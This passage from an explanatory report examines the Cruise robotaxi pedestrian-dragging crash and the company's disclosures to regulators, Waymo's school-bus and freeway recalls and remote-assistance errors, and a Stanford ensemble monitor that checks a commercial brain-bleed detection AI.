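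Exponent found no sign that any sensor, computer or other hardware had failed, and no software fault of the kind the car's self-checks are meant to detect. Each part worked as specified, but with incorrect information about where the woman was.

### What the sensors had recorded

The car's sensors had collected a good deal of evidence that she was underneath:

- A camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her in the next lane.
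- The software had tracked her for more than half a minute, then lost her within a few feet of the car.
- The anti-lock brakes had reacted when the left front wheel ran over her, about 1.6 seconds before the car moved off.
- A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest.

The software even detected her legs briefly while she was under the car, but it did not classify or track them. No part of it combined these clues to infer that a person might be trapped. It reported a collision to the remote assistants, but it treated its wrong account of the crash as fact, so that error went unreported.

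A check on its wheels finally stopped the car. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion, and at 3.8 seconds the traction control reacted to a slipping wheel. Over the next two seconds, the left rear wheel's rotation diverged from the others'. The software classified this as a malfunction that impaired its ability to drive, and stopped the car. Otherwise, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m), according to Quinn Emanuel.

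This check worked because it did not depend on recognizing a person or knowing where she was. But it was meant to detect a mechanical problem, so it reacted only after the wheels had been slipping for some time. Exponent calls the result an "immediate stop", though the car was moving at no more than 7.7 mph and took another three seconds to stop.

### A safe state that depended on perception

When a self-driving car cannot continue its trip, it should reach a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal, since the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise preferred its cars to stop away from moving traffic, which is usually safer.

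The car was already in a safer state for the woman when it first stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it left that state to try to reach one that its designers considered better.

Keeping a stopped car's brakes on requires no information about who is nearby, and neither does inserting a reactor's control rods. But to pull over safely, a car has to detect where the lane ends, whether the space ahead is free and whether anyone is underneath. Cruise's fallback relied on the same perception system that had lost track of the woman, so the error that led the software to pull over also kept it from detecting the danger of doing so. A Simplex monitor that relied on the same tracking data would have made the same mistake.

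### What could have kept the car still

One option is a separate check before the car moves again. For example, if the anti-lock brakes react just after the car hits something that isn't a vehicle, the car could stay still until a person has looked. This takes no image recognition, and in San Francisco the signal came early enough. But anti-lock brakes also react when a car brakes hard on a slippery road, so the rule would sometimes hold a car in traffic after it hit a plastic cone. It could also miss a person trapped between the wheels. A camera or touch sensor under the car would give more direct evidence, but it would add hardware that dirt can block.

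A remote assistant could have helped if the car had waited. According to Koopman, the assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car had been moving for up to three seconds. One later reported that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision, even if they hold up traffic.

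Remote help also has weaknesses. The first clip the assistants received was three seconds long and showed only the collision. They described the event as a minor collision, so Cruise initially gave it a lower severity rating. The car would also have to stay still by default, because otherwise a lost connection would leave the decision to the software again.

The simplest rule is for the car to stay still after every collision until a person allows it to move. This rule works even if the software misjudges where the impact was, as long as it detects one. But the car would block a lane after each minor bump, and another driver could hit it or an ambulance could be unable to get past. San Francisco officials had already criticized Cruise for cars that got stuck and obstructed traffic and emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design.

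Cruise estimated in its recall report that the flaw could cause a collision that risked serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that its cars were in a collision of some kind every 50,000 miles, and that after each one the car blocked a lane for ten minutes while someone came to check. Preventing one such serious collision would then take 200 to 2,000 stops and block lanes for 33 to 333 hours. If a remote assistant could clear each car in 30 seconds, the total would fall to between 1.7 and 17 hours. A short wait therefore seems worthwhile, provided that the assistant can see enough to decide whether the car can move.

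Cruise's estimate may also be optimistic. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles. If the true rate were one such event in 100 million miles, the chance of at least one by then would have been about 5%, compared with about 39% if the rate were one in 10 million. A single crash can't establish the rate, but it fits the higher end of the range better.

Putting a person back in the car would probably have prevented the dragging too. The Tempe operator had to stay alert through many uneventful miles, but a person in this car would almost certainly have noticed the impact. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

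Cruise instead changed the collision detection software and recalled all 950 of its driverless systems to install the update. The company said the new version would have kept the car still on October 2. Like Uber's simulation after the Tempe crash, this shows the developer fixed the known case. The recall report doesn't describe how the new version responds to other collisions, and the published version of Exponent's report leaves out the tables that set the original responses. Outsiders therefore can't check whether another kind of impact might still make a car move when it shouldn't.

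### Who saw the full video

Cruise had better evidence than anyone else. Its 45-second video from nine cameras showed the whole event, including the dragging. The video was ready at 2:14 a.m. on October 3, but employees did not receive a link until 6:28 a.m. because the company's software notified them only after uploading all the other data from the car. By then, an engineering director had worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and had told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the day's first meeting with officials.

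Senior staff were preoccupied with early news reports that blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, so the company showed reporters a clip of the Nissan's impact that ended before the dragging. Executives discussed the dragging that morning but decided not to correct the company's public statement. Press staff continued to tell reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

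Cruise planned to play the full video in its meetings with officials and wait for questions. The employee sharing his screen was using a home internet connection that repeatedly interrupted the video.

| Audience | What Cruise presented on October 3 | When the audience had the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator | A video that cut out before the car moved again | October 3, 1:40 p.m. |
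| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, played several times without interruption | October 3, 3:30 p.m. |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed | October 13 |
| CPUC | A phone call that left out the dragging | October 19 |

Cruise did not bring up the dragging in any of these briefings. Only the city officials, who saw the video clearly, asked about it. At the NHTSA meeting, a regulator asked whether remote assistants could detect a trapped pedestrian and whether the sensors could. Cruise's engineer answered yes to both, according to the meeting notes. He did not say that the software in this car had failed to detect one.

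The DMV and Cruise disagree about how much of the video Cruise showed the department. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned of the later movement from another agency. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting said they had played the full video, but one agreed with the DMV, and an examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Cruise had played the full video and that connection problems had kept officials from seeing the end. The CPUC and Cruise also disagree about whether Cruise offered to show the video during their phone call.

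Cruise's written reports worked no better. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's first two reports, which a paralegal prepared with little supervision, didn't mention the dragging. The third did, a month after the crash. NHTSA staff discovered the dragging once they had the video. A regulator with the complete recording can check what happened in a crash instead of relying on the developer's summary.

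The recording was almost the only way to find out about the dragging. But one Cruise engineer warned colleagues that anyone could work out that the car had moved by comparing footage from before the impact with a social media video of where it ended up. City officials could also pass on what they had seen. On October 6, *Forbes* reported the dragging, citing a local politician, after Cruise had declined to answer its questions.

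Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive them. It pointed out that a company trying to hide the video would be unlikely to send it to NHTSA the same day. But employees recalled a colleague's relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, and it was working for the companies it was judging. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's.

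### The end of the robotaxi service

On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Two days later, the company stopped its driverless cars in every city. The chief executive resigned, Cruise dismissed nine other executives, and in December it laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

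The CPUC's penalty was small. Cruise offered $75,000, but a judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days the commission lacked the full details. Cruise eventually agreed to the higher figure and to give the CPUC and NHTSA reports of its collisions in California, according to Claims Journal (2024). SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) reports that the regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million.

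NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 over the incomplete crash reports. In a November agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. The following month, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it.

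## Remote helpers, bus cameras and recalls: Waymo and school buses, 2025–2026

When Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian, its remote assistants connected too late to stop it. In Austin, Texas, a driverless taxi from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had time to get remote help. It stopped for a school bus and waited for a remote helper's answer, but the answer was wrong, so the taxi drove past the bus. There were dozens of such incidents, and cameras on the buses revealed many of them.

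When an American school bus stops in the road to let children on or off, its red lights flash and a stop sign swings out from its side. Drivers must stop and stay stopped, because children may step out from in front of the bus, where approaching drivers can't see them.

### From a video in Atlanta to a recall

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta toward the right side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove off along its left side, passing close to students getting off and going past the extended stop arm. A video of the maneuver reached the news.

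NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 17. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists the incident in the Atlanta video as the only one known but rates the likelihood of earlier ones as high. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and bystanders are rarely in a position to film an incident. If they film one in 20, one video suggests about 20 incidents.

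In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the first known case to the same day, September 22, when its monitoring detected a car that had slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then driven on too early. The report does not give the location. In October, engineers investigating an increase in such events found a cause.

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If the software calculates that the car is in the way of one, it moves the car. This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. Then a software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

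By this account, the sensors had not failed and the car had already responded to the bus. Two rules, each sensible by itself, caused a silent failure when a change to a third part of the software made them conflict.

Waymo updated its cars in stages between November 5 and November 17, ahead of its normal release schedule, so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over clearing the way. On December 2, its safety board decided on a recall after reviewing evidence that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall, filed on December 10, covers 3,067 cars. Waymo owned and had already updated all of them, so the filing was mainly a public record of the defect and the remedy. The company knew of 12 citations related to the defect, the last from November 14, and of no collisions.

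On November 5, Waymo told the Austin Independent School District that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district replied on November 20 that it had documented 19 illegal passes that school year, five of them since Waymo's letter. The passes averaged 1.5 a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. The rollout began on November 5 and didn't reach some cars until November 17, so the five later passes don't prove that the fix had failed.

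The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee they would obey the law. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had suspended service during those hours and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced the recall on December 5 but refused to suspend service. It said it believed the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

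### Incidents after the fix

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation director, says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that "another two or three violations" followed. A short test could not have ruled out further violations. By the rule of three, even a hundred encounters without an error would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

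By mid-January 2026, the district's count had reached 24. On January 23, the NTSB opened its own investigation, according to Education Week (2026). NHTSA's first inquiry stayed open until November 6, when the agency replaced it with a "recall query" covering 2,895 cars, which examines whether a recall has fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. The agency treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). News reports still give Austin's total as 19, the figure from the district's letter a year earlier.

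Most of the incidents came after the fix, but the periods before and after it differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before November 17, 2025. If NHTSA counted incidents until it opened the query, about 35 school weeks followed. In that case, even if weekly incidents had fallen by three-quarters, about half of the total would still have come after the fix. A growing fleet would also meet more buses. Waymo's update may therefore have helped a good deal and still have been inadequate.

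NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. The update may not have fully corrected the defect, or some cars may have passed buses for other reasons. The recall describes cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off too soon. But Hafezizadeh said that some cars had not stopped at all, which the rule about blocking a bus does not obviously explain.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". St-Pierre (2026) adds in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that the company will answer NHTSA's questions and welcomes further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

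If the statement about citations is accurate, it is evidence of progress. Austin's count rose by five between late November and mid-January, or about one per school week. At that pace, Austin would have counted more than 20 further violations in the school weeks between March and early November. Zero citations would be very unlikely if nothing had changed and the district was still issuing tickets as before.

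But citations miss some incidents. Waymo's first known case produced no citation, and most places can issue one only if an officer or a camera catches the car. The company has not said how many times since March its own monitoring has recorded one of its cars passing a stopped bus.

### The helper who answered "No"

The best-documented case is described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a page of preliminary findings based partly on video. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the weather was clear.

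An empty Waymo car approaching from the other direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car's software sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the eastbound lane next to the Waymo car, and then a helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed, but nobody was hit.

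People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus. The Waymo car had done better than the human drivers around it until a person gave it false information.

The helper in Austin missed the failure even though conditions were about as favorable as they get for human supervision of a driverless car. The software sent the helper the right question while the car was standing still, so the helper did not have to notice a problem unprompted or react within a second. In Tempe, the software never alerted the operator in time.

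The NTSB has not said why. The helper may have had a poor view, may have looked at an image taken when the strobing lights were dark, or may have inferred from passing cars that the road was open. Automation bias is a less plausible explanation here than in Tempe, because the car had stopped and requested information instead of proposing to go.

The design of the question matters as well. Suppose that helpers answer it correctly 98% of the time, and that 900 out of every 1,000 such questions concern buses that really are loading. The figures are invented, but they show how trustworthy a "No" would be:

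| Bus's signals | Questions | Helper answers "Yes" | Helper answers "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 900 | 882 | 18 |
| Not active | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| Total | 1,000 | 884 | 116 |

Of all the answers, 2% are wrong, but among the "No" answers about 16% are (18 of 116). The better the software is at stopping for the right buses, the larger the share of the helper's "No" answers that will be mistakes.

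A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past a place where children may be crossing, while a wrong "Yes" keeps it waiting behind or opposite a parked bus. Waymo could therefore let a "Yes" take effect at once but require a second opinion on a "No". In the example, 116 of the 1,000 questions would need a second opinion. That opinion would help most if it were based on different evidence, such as a longer video clip, rather than the same poor picture.

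### How remote assistance works

The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. Waymo's helpers answer questions and make suggestions, but they do not steer or brake. The car's software does the driving and normally makes first contact with the helpers. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that the company uses remote operators when a car encounters a situation it cannot handle on its own.

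Remote assistance therefore catches only problems that the software detects. A car that wrongly calculated that it was blocking a bus would not have requested help, so even a perfect helper could not have prevented those incidents.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 helpers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. About half are in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest are in the Philippines. The American group includes an emergency response team that deals with collisions, the police and towing.

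These figures put a limit on how closely people can supervise the fleet. If all the cars are in use and each helper deals with one car at a time, the average car can get at most

$$\frac{70}{3{,}000} \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} = 84 \text{ seconds}$$

of human attention per hour. That is enough for a few short questions, but not for anyone to watch a car continuously.

The average also applies only when cars need help at different times. During a power cut in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled at intersections and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. If 700 cars asked for help at once and each question took 30 seconds, 70 helpers would need five minutes to answer them all. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo car. A car that stays stopped until a person is certain can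 also do harm, as Cruise's obstructions did.

The fullest public account of remote assistance comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey's office, which sent 14 questions to seven companies on February 3, 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote helpers intervene. Waymo was the only one with helpers overseas, and a substantial share of its helpers had no US driver's license. The delay on the connection between car and helper varied widely, and each company had set its own limit for how much delay was safe.

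The inquiry found weaknesses in disclosure and standards but did not measure how often helpers are wrong. Much of the attention went to where helpers work, but this played no part in the January incident, since that helper was in Michigan. The missing error rate is more important because, without knowing how many questions helpers answer, nobody outside the companies can tell whether one wrong "No" is a rare event among millions of answers or a sign of a common problem.

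In a letter to NHTSA, Markey described the industry as "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators" and asked for federal oversight. NHTSA had already questioned Waymo about remote assistance on December 3, 40 days before the helper in Michigan gave the wrong answer. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) begins by asking what role remote assistance plays near school buses and how the car or the helper decides that the car may proceed.

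### What the cameras on the buses add

Austin put cameras on all 519 of its school buses in 2024 to catch human drivers who passed them illegally. The district used to see 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year and now sees a little over 7,000, a drop that Hafezizadeh attributes to fewer repeat offenders. The cameras also turned out to be a good way to supervise robotaxis, though nobody had planned for that.

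A camera on the bus shares no sensors or software with the car, and its task is much easier. The Waymo car had to work out from a distance whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus and whether its signals were on. The bus's camera system records vehicles that pass while the stop arm is out, and it can get the arm's position directly from the bus. In terms of the difficulty model, low sun or an odd viewing angle might make the scene hard for the car, but neither makes it harder for the bus's system to establish that the arm was out.

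The cameras also give the evidence to someone other than the car's owner. After the Cruise crash, regulators depended heavily on a video that the company controlled. In Austin, when Waymo wrote that updates were in place, the district could contradict it within two weeks because it had its own recordings. The district has interests too, since it issues $300 tickets, but anyone who doubts a ticket can look at the footage.

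Koopman similarly observes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because it had automatic cameras. Atlanta, which relied on people to witness incidents, recorded six. The difference between the two cities' counts may be due more to how incidents were detected than to how the cars drove.

The cameras record only what happens next to a bus, so they would not catch a car that ignores a crossing guard or enters a flooded road. They also produce evidence only after the car has passed, which is too late to protect a child who was crossing. In one of the Austin incidents, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was in the road.

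Video from outside the car also cannot show why it moved. The January 12 footage looks like another software failure, and only the car's records show that the helper answered "No". NHTSA can demand such records. Its December letter asked for video of any remote assistance, the paths the software had planned and an explanation of each decision that led to a violation. A company that fails to answer can be fined up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million. NHTSA had a reason to ask because the district's cameras had shown that something was wrong and how often.

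Buses could also send a warning before a car reaches them. School Bus Fleet describes a product from HAAS Alert that warns approaching drivers through their dashboards that a bus has stopped. A robotaxi that received a signal like this could stay stopped even if its cameras or a remote helper indicated that it could go. The signal would have to be reliable, and the robotaxi could not treat its absence as permission to go, because many buses would not carry the equipment.

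### Closed freeways and the power to keep cars off the road

Waymo's cars have also repeated errors on freeways. In April and May 2026, several in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. Waymo temporarily restricted where the cars could drive and recalled nearly 3,900 of them in June, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of similar incidents. In one, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

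Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy. The other concerns how cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. A car was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on November 6.

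School buses, closed lanes and hand signals all involve temporary rules that override the usual ones. Cones close a lane that is normally open, and a school bus's stop sign applies only while it is extended. Koopman expects a system trained end to end, from sensor data to driving, to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules. He doesn't claim this caused the school-bus incidents, and Waymo's account of the first ones suggests a conflict between rules instead.

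Waymo and the authorities handled the risk in the meantime quite differently. Another 2026 recall covered cars that could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps while it developed a remedy.

| Error | Limit on driving in the meantime | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | None; Waymo refused to stay off Austin's roads during school hours | Complete on November 17, 2025, but incidents continued |
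| Driving into standing water | Stricter weather limits and changed maps by April 20, 2026 | In development when Waymo filed the recall |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | No freeways, in California by order and elsewhere by Waymo's choice | In development in late November 2026 |

A limit of this kind suits a black box well because it works even if nobody yet understands the fault. For example, a car that is not on a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. But the company has to give up trips, and in Austin it would have given up many, because the hours the district named add up to more than eight a day and include both rush hours.

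The school district also had less power than California's regulator. It could make requests, threaten legal action and issue tickets, but it could not take the cars off the road. Koopman sees no sign that Texas imposed any consequence on Waymo, although a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their license. He proposes a point system for driverless cars, under which repeated violations would force a company to stop driving in the conditions where they occurred. A single software driver covers as many miles as thousands of people, so it will collect more tickets than any one of them even if it drives better. The points would therefore have to depend on miles driven or on the number of buses the cars encounter.

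### What the injury record can and cannot show

Waymo argues that its cars are much safer than human drivers. Fortune reports that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis compares the cars' injury crashes per mile with a benchmark for people driving in similar conditions.

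The result is hard to dismiss because the distance is large and injury crashes are common enough to count. The figure includes every injury crash the cars were involved in, so it doesn't depend on Waymo's opinion of who was at fault. Waymo did the analysis itself, but outsiders can check part of it because the company has to report its crashes to NHTSA. The benchmark is less certain. Drivers don't report every minor crash, and the benchmark depends on how an analyst corrects for this and on which roads and times of day count as similar. Still, the benchmark would have to be very wrong to turn an 82% advantage into a disadvantage.

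Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. At the national rate, 270 million miles of ordinary driving would produce only about 2.8.

The injury record also provides almost no information about school buses. None of the passes that Waymo attributed to the recalled defect led to a collision, so the record includes none of them. Even ten times as many passes without a collision would have left the 82% figure unchanged.

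Even passes that did cause injuries might not be visible in the overall crash rate. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, a rate invented for illustration. Over 270 million miles they would have 1,080, and Waymo's cars, with 82% fewer, would have about 194. Two more crashes, each injuring a child beside a school bus, would raise Waymo's total to 196 and reduce its advantage from 82% to 81.8%. An average over all driving mostly reflects common situations, so a car can have an excellent average while repeating the same dangerous mistake in a rare one.

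Pooling data from different software versions hides changes in a similar way. The August 2025 release was in wide use for about nine weeks. At two million miles a week, the cars drove some 18 million miles with it, less than 7% of the total. If that release had doubled the rate of injury crashes, the overall advantage would have dropped only from 82% to about 81%.

Before the cause was widely known, Koopman wrote that if the school-bus violations turned out to be new, they would undermine safety claims based on large numbers of past miles. Waymo's recall report supports the idea that they were new. The company's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and the release that introduced the error came out the following month.

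A more useful measure would compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers illegally pass the stopped school buses they meet. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, whereas Waymo maintained that its cars were better. Austin's school district recorded 24 Waymo violations in roughly half a school year, or about 0.7% of the approximately 3,500 that all drivers together would have committed in that time. Waymo's cars therefore did as badly as the average driver if they made up 0.7% of the traffic that met stopped buses, and ten times worse if they made up 0.07%, or about one vehicle in 1,500.

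Waymo presumably knows how many stopped school buses its cars have encountered, and NHTSA asked for the number in its December letter, but neither has published it. The average driver is also a weak standard for comparison. School Bus Fleet cites a survey estimate of 39.3 million illegal passes nationwide in a year, and a company can correct all its cars at once, which nobody can do with millions of drivers.

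A commenter on Koopman's post asked whether it might be worth accepting cars that are less safe in a few rare situations if they prevent many deaths and injuries overall. The argument has some force, even for the hours the district wanted Waymo to avoid. Suppose the cars drive 50,000 miles a week in Austin during those hours, and human drivers would otherwise drive the same miles and have injury crashes at the invented rate of four per million. Keeping the cars off the road would cause about one additional injury crash every six weeks. Over the same six weeks, it would prevent about nine illegal passes, at the rate of 1.5 a week that the district reported in November 2025. Counting injuries alone, the suspension would be justified only if at least one pass in nine hurt someone, and none of the known ones did.

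The calculation treats all injuries as equal, although a child hit by a car is likely to be hurt worse than a driver in a typical minor crash. It also leaves out any option between normal service and none. Koopman mentions two smaller steps, putting safety drivers in the cars and routing the cars around buses whose positions are available online. Rerouting would reduce Waymo's mileage far less than an eight-hour daily shutdown, so it could be worthwhile even if very few passes would hurt anyone.

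## Five models checking a hospital's brain-scan reader

In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded a car's mistake whether or not Waymo noticed it. A hospital that uses AI to read scans has no separate record like that. If the program overlooks bleeding in a patient's brain, somebody has to look at the scan again to find the mistake. Researchers at Stanford University tried to automate that second look with five neural networks, which read each scan alongside a commercial program.

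Bleeding inside the skull can kill within hours. Doctors look for it with a CT scan, a stack of X-ray slices through the head. Several companies sell programs that flag suspected bleeds so that a radiologist can read those scans first. The product Stanford tested, which the study does not name, had FDA clearance. It answers yes or no and marks suspicious slices, but it doesn't indicate how far to trust each answer. Its maker has not disclosed its design or training data.

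Many hospitals don't check such products after installing them. A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a plan for surveillance after deployment in only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools. According to *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*, by Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues, most buyers cannot measure performance themselves and have to rely on the vendor.

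A detector can perform quite differently in a hospital than in its FDA application. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) reports how a commercial bleed detector performed on 48,208 scans. It detected 81.5% of the 3,136 bleeds and missed about 580, compared with a detection rate of 93.6% in the data behind its clearance. It detected 95.9% of large bleeds but only 75.2% of small ones. It also raised false alarms on 2.6% of scans without a bleed, down from 7.7% in the clearance data, so part of the gap in detection may come from a less sensitive setting.

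### From agreement to advice

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called the Ensembled Monitoring Model. Like the product, each of the five networks judges whether a scan shows a bleed. Ordinary software then counts how many of the five agree with the product. Like MIT's steering network beside Autopilot, the monitor needs only the input and output of the system it checks.

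According to Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, the count determines one of three confidence levels, which the radiologist sees as green, yellow or red. Green means the radiologist can trust the product's answer more than usual, and yellow means about as much as usual. Red means the radiologist should consider setting the answer aside and reading the scan in the conventional way.

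The thresholds depend on the product's answer. If it reports a bleed, the level is red when two or fewer of the five networks agree. If it reports no bleed, the level is red only when none agree. The second rule is stricter to limit false alarms, because "no bleed" is by far the more common answer in most hospital departments.

The five networks are image classifiers from the ResNet and DenseNet families, adapted to read a block of slices together. Fang and colleagues trained them on 18,370 head scans that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) released for a 2019 competition. About 41% of those scans showed a bleed.

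### The test on 2,919 scans

The 2,919 test scans came from Stanford. Of these, 1,315 showed a bleed and 1,604 did not. The study's counts imply that the product missed 532 of the bleeds and reported a bleed on 60 scans that had none. It was right on 79.7% of the scans but detected only 59.5% of the bleeds.

| Product's answer | Networks that agree | Confidence level | Scans | Product is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
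| Bleed | 5 | Green | 653 | 97% |
| Bleed | 3 or 4 | Yellow | about 130 | about 85% |
| Bleed | 0 to 2 | Red | about 60 | about 67% |
| No bleed | 5 | Green | 964 | 88% |
| No bleed | 1 to 4 | Yellow | about 990 | about 68% |
| No bleed | 0 | Red | about 120 | about 19% |

The green rows follow directly from the study's counts. The others are estimates worked back from the accuracy gains and false-alarm rates that Fang and colleagues report. Across both answers, 55% of scans were green, 38% yellow and 6% red. The product was right on about 91% of the green scans, 70% of the yellow and 35% of the red, so the levels do sort reliable answers from unreliable ones.

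The monitor was less good at catching errors. It marked only about 120 of the product's 592 errors red, or one in five. It marked another 138, or 23%, green because all five networks made the same errors. The remaining 335 or so were yellow, which gives the radiologist no particular reason to look harder.

Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports that the monitor failed to detect the product's error in only 4% of cases. That figure comes from dividing the 138 shared errors by all 2,919 scans, most of which contained no error to detect. An error also counted as detected if even one of the five networks disagreed.

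The 138 green errors are the most worrying, because the monitor gives a radiologist extra confidence in a wrong answer. In 117 of them, the patient had a bleed that all six systems missed. Fang and colleagues found that the shared errors mostly involved extremely subtle bleeds or features that strongly resembled blood. About one in eight of the "no bleed" answers with full agreement was wrong. The proportion would be much lower in a department with few bleeds. If 5% of scans showed one, about 0.9% of green "no bleed" answers would be wrong, compared with 2.2% of all the product's "no bleed" answers.

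Adding networks improved the monitor at first, with most of the benefit coming from the first four. More training scans also helped, up to about 10,000. Neither change removes the errors that all the networks share. Fang and colleagues suggest addressing those by training on artificial scans with difficult bleeds.

### False alarms and how common bleeding is

Almost half of the test scans showed a bleed, a much higher share than in most hospital departments. Fang and colleagues therefore resampled their data to imitate departments where 30%, 15% or 5% of scans show one. The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers per 10,000 scans, counting only red levels as alarms. It treats the false-alarm rates as shares of all scans because that interpretation best fits the study's counts.

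| Product's answer | Scans with a bleed | Product's errors | Errors marked red | Correct answers marked red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 30% | 260 | 80 | 89 |
| Bleed | 15% | 320 | 100 | 45 |
| Bleed | 5% | 360 | 110 | 14 |
| No bleed | 30% | 1,210 | 230 | 110 |
| No bleed | 15% | 610 | 110 | 130 |
| No bleed | 5% | 200 | 40 | 140 |

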